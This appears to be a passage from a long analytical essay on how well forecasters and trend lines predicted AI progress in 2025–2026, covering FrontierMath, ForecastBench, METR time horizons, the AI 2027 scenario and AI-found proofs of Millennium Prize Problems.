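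The number of questions also overstates how much evidence there is. Todd counts five of their own formal forecasts, three of which were within the stated interval, while the other two were much too low. When errors are correlated, n questions provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors. If it is 0.5, five questions provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high, since faster progress in AI raises mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together. When progress is fast, the most optimistic group will usually look the most accurate, as the experts did on AI in the XPT.

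Todd also scored some forecasts before their deadlines, which creates the same bias as early resolution did on Metaculus. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the figure was already $100 billion in July. But it won't be clear until the end of the year whether Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies was too high. The FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and those were also too low in every group.

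### Percentage points and log-odds

Todd gives two reasons for their errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought about scores in percentage points. If a score grows by a constant factor, the same progress that raises it from 2% to 4% would later raise it from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts points would expect it to rise from 10% to only 12%.

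Growth by a constant factor can't continue for long, because a score can't exceed 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a score s, they are

ln(s / (1 − s))

| FrontierMath score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (November 2024) | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 40% (end of 2025) | 2 to 3 | −0.41 |
| 94% (September 2026) | 47 to 3 | 2.75 |

On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20.

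The two large jumps on FrontierMath also look more alike in log-odds (3.49 and 3.16) than in percentage points (38 and 54). The first took 13 months and the second about nine, so the monthly pace doubled in points, from 2.9 to 6.0, but rose by about 30% in log-odds, from 0.27 to 0.35.

One reason to use this scale comes from a standard model in educational testing, in which the log-odds of solving a problem equal the test taker's ability minus the problem's difficulty. If the problems are equally hard and ability rises steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line and the score follows the logistic curve used earlier for RE-Bench. FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate to research problems, so this pattern holds only roughly there.

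The table below extrapolates from two pairs of scores in different ways. The first pair, which LEAP panellists could have known in summer 2025, is a record of 1.03% for June 2024 and 19% for April 2025. The second pair is 2% in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025.

| Assumed growth | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant number of points | 34% | 66% |
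| Constant factor | over 100% | over 100% |
| Constant log-odds | 77% | 88% |
| The same, with a ceiling of 90% | 71% | 81% |
| Actual score | 40.7% | 94% |

Using log-odds gave the best forecast for September 2026, but its forecast for the end of 2025 was 36 points too high, while using percentage points gave one only about 7 points too low. A forecaster who applied Todd's correction in summer 2025 would have been much less accurate about the next six months.

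One weakness of log-odds is that small changes in very low scores affect them heavily. On a benchmark with about 300 problems, 1% is three problems. If the best model of June 2024 had solved three more problems, the log-odds forecast for the end of 2025 would have been about 65% instead of 77%.

Thinking in percentage points also can't fully explain the LEAP forecasts. The median expert's forecast of 31% for the end of 2025 is close to the straight line's 34%, but the line reaches 77% at the end of 2027, while the median expert forecast 55%. The typical expert must have expected progress to slow from about 1.8 percentage points a month to 1.0.

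### Superforecasters as the benchmark

In LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark it also runs. Every two weeks, AI systems get 500 yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so newer AI systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty to make them comparable.

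Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If the trend in AI scores continued in a straight line, they estimate that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The LEAP panel expected it to take longer. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the summary left out their reservations, which were in the full report. Many superforecasters had given early dates because they thought the benchmark favoured AI. It has many data-heavy questions, it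 compares AI with a single round of human forecasts from 2024, and it tests so many systems that one might win by luck.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the reputation of superforecasters, but the objection is sound. The 2028 date alone doesn't show whether forecasters expected AI to get very good at forecasting or thought this test was easy to beat.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity, led by one from the company Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The test therefore found no clear difference in accuracy, but it didn't establish that the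 systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. LEAP had asked when AI would beat superforecasters, whereas the institute considers the ForecastBench results more consistent with parity. Even so, AI reached parity earlier than all three medians had implied, and about four months before the date on the trend line.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts were two years old and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they can update their forecasts. It also suggested that the AI systems may have copied market prices. ForecastBench's main contest gives them the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5 had submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the prices they saw, after correcting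 for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots on 99 questions, from January to April 2026. To choose the team, Metaculus took the ten bots that had done best on other questions in the same season. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes is

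100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score therefore means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

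On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −1.25, they gave it about 1% less. The spring difference was not statistically significant, but nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

By November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) had concluded that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, citing two contests, ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Most of the leading systems are specialised, adding searches and other steps to a language model. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind them.

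### Difficulty estimates from AI

AI forecasters could make difficulty estimates much cheaper. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for its forecast of the MATH score. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI forecaster could answer the same questions about a hundred benchmarks on the same day, with several thresholds for each, which would make the benchmarks easy to compare. It could also answer reworded versions of each question to show how much its answers depend on the wording.

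It is unclear whether the estimates would be accurate. The Metaculus contest covered events due within a few months, while questions about hard benchmarks often run for years. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions when the institute announced parity, although the institute planned to add numerical questions in autumn 2026. A new benchmark may also have no market price or human forecast for an AI to start from, and if it does have one, an AI that copies it adds no information.

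Asking many AI systems would not necessarily help much either. In the spring contest, combining more than about ten bots made the forecasts worse. In a Metaculus survey of the bots' makers, the ten best-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Bots that rely on similar models are likely to make the same mistakes.

AI forecasters also seem to share human forecasters' main weakness in this area, which is underestimating AI progress. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have done so every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September.

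Metaculus might make this worse by telling its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for most questions, but on a benchmark it encourages the bots to forecast that the record will hardly move. Forecasters in the 2021 Metaculus tournament made the same mistake on COCO.

AI forecasters are hard to test on past benchmark results because a model may have learned the results in training. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus says that it distrusts claims of AI matching superforecasters on questions that had already resolved, partly for this reason. A reliable test has to use open questions and wait for them to resolve.

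Conditional forecasts would be especially useful for measuring difficulty. A forecaster could say when AI will pass a benchmark if general AI progress continues at its current pace, and when it will if progress slows to half that pace. Forecasting two benchmarks under the same assumed pace would separate their difficulty from the forecaster's views about AI as a whole. Markets rarely offer such questions, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander writes that researchers are working on a new test, with results due within a few months.

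## METR time horizons: forecasts against trend lines

Anyone can forecast a benchmark result by extending a trend line through past results. If people's forecasts are no more accurate than the trend line, they add little to what past scores show. METR's time horizons are a good test case because they have grown exponentially for years and several forecasters have published forecasts of them.

### From human hours to a time horizon

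Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. METR hires skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists, gives them software tasks and times them. The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file. One of the longer ones, speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then has AI systems attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

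p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task, t is the task's length for humans, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore completes about half of five-hour tasks and about 80% of one-hour tasks.

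The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes people, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which requires no forecast. It can rate a task at four hours before any AI has tried it, and the rating stays the same whether or not labs work on such tasks. A forecast is needed only to estimate when AI's horizon will reach a certain length. The simplest forecast extends the trend, and Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, it would reach a working month, 167 hours, around mid-2029. Extending the trend from only the 2024 and 2025 models gives a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but Kwa and colleagues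 had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models.

### Which line to extend

In January 2026 METR revised its task set, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The table shows the doubling times METR measured with each set and the 50% horizon that each doubling time implies for the end of 2026. The projections start from Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late November 2025 with a horizon of 4.8 hours on the old tasks and 5.3 hours on the new ones.

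| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | End of 2026, old tasks | End of 2026, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 62 hours | 124 hours |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, so extending a trend line still takes judgement about whether to trust the long history or the last two years.

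### Cotra's forecast for the 50% horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the figure because progress might have recently sped up.

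In February METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The task set had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By 5 March Cotra, who now worked at METR, considered the January forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

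*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If we take these figures at face value, the January forecast was nearly right, and the March guess was much too high unless a far better model appears in December.

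The November figures don't fit easily with the earlier ones, however. If the record had doubled every 3.6 months from 4.8 hours in November 2025, it would have reached about 31 hours by mid-September 2026 and 47 hours by 20 November. A likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time. If so, 27 hours on the new tasks corresponds to more on the scale Cotra was forecasting, perhaps 31 to 47 hours, depending on when the best model came out. The lower figure is well inside Cotra's range and the higher one is above it.

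### A target twelve times as wide as it is low

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra's forecast range, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, fits inside that interval, so the measurement was too imprecise to confirm or refute the forecast. The interval spans between three and four doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the pace METR reported in November and almost two years at the long-run pace.

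The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. Nearly all of Cotra's range was above 16 hours.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. If METR picks tasks that are easy for AI, it overestimates every model's horizon together, and the doubling time hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either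 direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

A different task set can still change the trend. When METR switched sets in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made past progress look faster although the models were the same. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5, partly because of the new task set. Their expected dates for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved about a year and a half earlier, partly for the same reason.

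### LEAP's forecasts for the 80% horizon

The LEAP panel forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May and gave the panel a starting record of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about double that record. By then, the oldest forecasts were 18 days old. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, presumably dating it from the model's announcement.

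In May, the new record beat the public's median forecast of 3 hours but not the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. For the experts' median to be right, progress would have had to almost stop for the rest of the year. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, November's 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours.

The forecasts look less arbitrary after conversion into doubling times. From 20 April to the end of the year is 255 days, so

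doubling time = 255 × ln 2 / ln(forecast / 1.5)

| Forecaster | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 255 days |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 216 days |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 209 days |
| Todd | 6 hours | 128 days |

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling time very close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues had published a year earlier, so extending that trend line would have given about the same answer. Todd's forecast, assuming the same starting point, matches the trend since 2023. The trend since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days, would have given a time horizon of 11 hours.

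For later years, the panel forecast slower growth than the trend line implies. A horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every 207 days reaches eight hours around the start of September 2027, but the median forecasts were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two medians imply that the doubling time would lengthen from about seven months in 2026 to nearly three years after that. This comparison is rough, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Some panellists may also have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. Still, the typical expert seems to have taken the trend seriously for eight months and given it little weight afterwards.

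### Have people improved on the line?

So far, forecasts that depart from the trend line have a poor record, whether they predict faster or slower progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 because labs were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. The best result that month was GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

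Other forecasts were too low. In late 2025 a play-money market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, gave a 69% chance that the longest time horizon would be below 12 hours. Its median was about 9 hours, close to the 8 hours implied by a seven-month doubling time. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, six months before the deadline. In early 2026 *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not come by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase each year.

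Kwa and colleagues also reported a doubling time of 143 days for the models of 2024. Extrapolating at that pace from the 110-minute horizon they gave for OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, gives 31 hours on 20 November 2026, close to METR's figure of 27 hours. The long-run pace gives only 13 hours. The better trend line is easy to pick in hindsight, and the match is partly luck because the tasks changed. Still, the forecasters' mistake in 2026 was mostly to put too much weight on the older trend, and they already had the information they needed to avoid it.

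Forecasters can, however, give reasons to expect a trend to change. Cotra argues that very long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can work on different parts of a month-long project at the same time. AIs that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle much larger projects by working in teams. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. On METR's tasks, which took up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time had been nearly the same. If they diverge for longer tasks, Cotra expects the usual horizon, based on solo time, to start growing faster than exponentially, which extrapolation from shorter tasks could not predict.

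### AI 2027 as a comparison

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario gave figures for many quantities, including the 80% horizon. In July 2026, after more data had come in, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the actual pace from 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The grade depends on the averaging method. In the first review, grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of its prediction.

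The 80% horizon received two grades because the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, which is roughly on schedule, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, which is about a third too slow.

A scenario also has no uncertainty interval. Todd points out that AI 2027 described the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later, so they would have expected reality to fall somewhat behind the scenario.

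By November the AI 2027 scenario was too slow on one important measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which AI 2027 had not expected until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

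### What other measures of difficulty capture

Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tasks on one scale, in a unit everyone understands. The main weakness is that people and AI find different things hard. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial puzzles, which people solve quickly and AI often can't, while AI can quickly do other work that would take people extremely long.

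Even within METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

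Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The choice of tasks may matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. METR's November tests included work that needs judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

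Human baseline scores show how well people do on the same test under the same rules. They include information that a time rating leaves out, such as how much better people do on RE-Bench with eight hours than with two. A low human score can also be a sign that a test is faulty. But a baseline is only one point on the scale, so if people score 90% and the best AI scores 30%, it doesn't show whether AI will need one year or five to catch up.

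Experts can rate a test's difficulty before anyone has attempted it, and they can explain what makes a problem hard, such as the need for an original idea. They are worse at judging what is hard for AI. Early on, for example, they dismissed MATH as far too hard for models.

Statistical scales use the AI results themselves. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one axis with a version of the testing model used above for FrontierMath:

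score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 12% on another, and a is 1 for both. The log-odds of these scores are 0 and about −2, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. Researchers can then use a newer model's score on the second benchmark alone to estimate its ability relative to the first benchmark too. This lets them track progress from saturated benchmarks to ones that are still hard for AI.

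This kind of scale measures difficulty for AI, which human time and expert ratings only approximate. But its units have no everyday meaning, as Nguyen and Fithian note. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to fix this by calibrating a similar scale against known human times, then using it to estimate human times for new benchmarks without hiring people to take them.

Such scales also share the limits of the benchmarks they are built from. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress since 2024 on several measures, including its index of many benchmarks, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees.

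A statistical scale and a trend line can together replace much of a human forecast. In the crude waiting-time formula given at the start, the scale gives the gap between the ability needed and current ability, and the trend gives the pace. A forecaster can still add a view on whether the pace will change, whether labs will work on the benchmark and how long they will take to publish a result.

Forecasts can also cover tests that the other measures can't. A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't be placed precisely on a statistical scale, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data. Researchers also can't measure how long people take to solve a problem that no one has solved. For such problems, the only alternatives to a forecast are experts' opinions and the number of years people have already spent on them.

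## Unsolved mathematical problems

In 2026 AI solved enough open mathematical problems to compare both forecasts and mathematicians' opinions with results.

The most famous were two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced prizes of $1 million each in 2000. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Most forecasters had expected AI to need years or decades longer.

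### How FrontierMath: Open Problems works

The original FrontierMath has problems with known answers. Epoch AI also runs a separate benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three reviews them.

A problem qualifies only if a computer program, called a verifier, can check a solution. Usually the AI has to construct something that is hard to find but easy to check. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to search them all.

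The board puts each problem in one of four tiers:

- **Moderately Interesting:** the problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly.
- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note.
- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

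These tiers rate a solution's significance, not its difficulty. A significant problem can turn out to have an easy solution that everyone missed.

Some of the problems may also be impossible. A verifier can't confirm that no object with the required properties exists, only that a given object has them. Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that at least 10% are very likely unsolvable and that the share is probably below 40%. The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026, so even a perfect AI might solve only 30 to 45 of them.

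This complicates any forecast about a single problem:

P(AI solves it by a date) = P(a checkable solution exists) × P(AI finds it by then, if it exists)

Suppose forecasters give each of two problems a 30% chance of being solved by AI. They might be 90% sure that the first has a solution and think AI has a one-in-three chance of finding it if it exists. They might be only 50% sure that the second has a solution, but think AI has a 60% chance of finding one if it exists. The forecasts are identical, although the second problem is much easier if it is solvable.

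### Forecasting the number of solutions

Epoch AI removes problems from FrontierMath Open Problems testing once someone solves them, and it publishes no percentage scores, so forecasters predict how many problems AI will solve. In *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, Metaculus asked what the official index would show on 1 May 2026, and 118 people answered.

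| Problems solved by AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | about 62.6% |
| 2 | 29.3% |
| More than 2 | 8.1% |

The correct answer was "1 or fewer". The forecast's log score was −0.47, compared with −1.10 for a forecast that gave each of the three answers a probability of one third. This was a good forecast, but it was of a small number over a short period, and it can't show whether the forecasters understood how hard the problems were.

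Since then, the count has depended on Epoch AI's labels as well as on AI's ability. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI proved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed. The problem was in the benchmark's lowest tier, and Epoch AI removed it in July 2026 because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough.

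The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records more decisions about whether to credit humans or AI. On 11 August Epoch AI listed a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, because the team that solved it had used AI but couldn't clearly separate its contribution from their own. A day later Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people would probably not have found without AI, and moved several problems into that category. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories.

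By mid-September, AI had solved or been essential to several problems on the list, compared with at most one in May. But the count can change without AI solving anything new, because removing a problem can lower it and relabelling one can raise it.

### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, as Todd reports. Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold expected it sooner. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. In June 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. In February 2026, a related market, listed beside Manifold's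 *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?*, stood at 27% for AI doing so by the end of 2028.

These forecasts have different deadlines, but a yearly rate makes them comparable. If the chance is the same every year and adds up to p over T years, the chance per year is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

| Forecast | Made in | Chance that AI solves a problem | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
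| Survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 39.3% before 2030 | 10% |
| Manifold | July 2025 | 31% before 2030 | 8% |
| Manifold | February 2026 | 27% by the end of 2028 | 10% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030 | 8% |

The platforms' forecasts agree closely, and they imply a yearly chance of a solution about four times as high as the researchers' answer does. If that yearly chance stays constant, the researchers' answer implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, and the January 2025 Metaculus forecast implies about 15%. Both figures are probably higher than the forecasters would have given, because anyone who expected AI to improve would have put more of their probability in later years.

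Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". Todd had not expected AI to do so well on the original FrontierMath so soon, and had thought finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

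The Metaculus median also moved in the wrong direction, from December 2033 in January 2025 to July 2036 six months later and December 2035 in June 2026. Some of this shift is expected, because if the chance of a solution is the same every year, each year without one makes the median a year later. But the median became two years later in 17 months, so the forecasters as a group gave no visible weight to what AI achieved during that time, including gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. With only 14 to 17 forecasters, however, a few changed answers could explain the movement.

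Larger groups also disagreed about when the next Millennium Prize Problem would be solved. When Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed, its 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance to a solution by anyone. In November 2025, 61 forecasters on the same site gave less than a 25% chance to a solution before 2028, as the lower quartile of their forecasts for the date of the next solution was October 2028. That month, 230 forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave AI a 38% chance.

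### Two proofs in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that a smooth flow can, in a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop working. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spins faster as its core shrinks.

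OpenAI had started only a week before. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), it began running an unreleased model on all six remaining problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of them. Up to 10,000 copies of the model ran at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, took another 17 hours.

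Outside forecasters could not have known about this model, which had been in training only since late August. But OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," so better access to the labs might not have corrected the forecasts.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs the next day. The median forecast for the problem among 21 people on Metaculus had been December 2059, 33 years after the release.

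### A proof and its official resolution

The Metaculus question with the median of December 2035 requires the AI to be "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. Both conditions can delay the resolution until years after an AI finds a proof.

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof on its own website. The Riemann proof had no conventional paper in late November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Someone must turn 17 million lines of code into an article that referees can read, and they then need time to check it.

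It is also debatable whether either AI worked independently. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion, so that proof probably doesn't qualify. The case for Navier–Stokes is stronger. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

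If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2029 and Metaculus accepts it, the question will resolve three years after AI produced the proof and a little over six years before the expected date. The proof itself came more than nine years before that date. If Metaculus decides that the AI didn't work independently, the question will stay open, and its expected date will be an even weaker measure of how hard the mathematics was.

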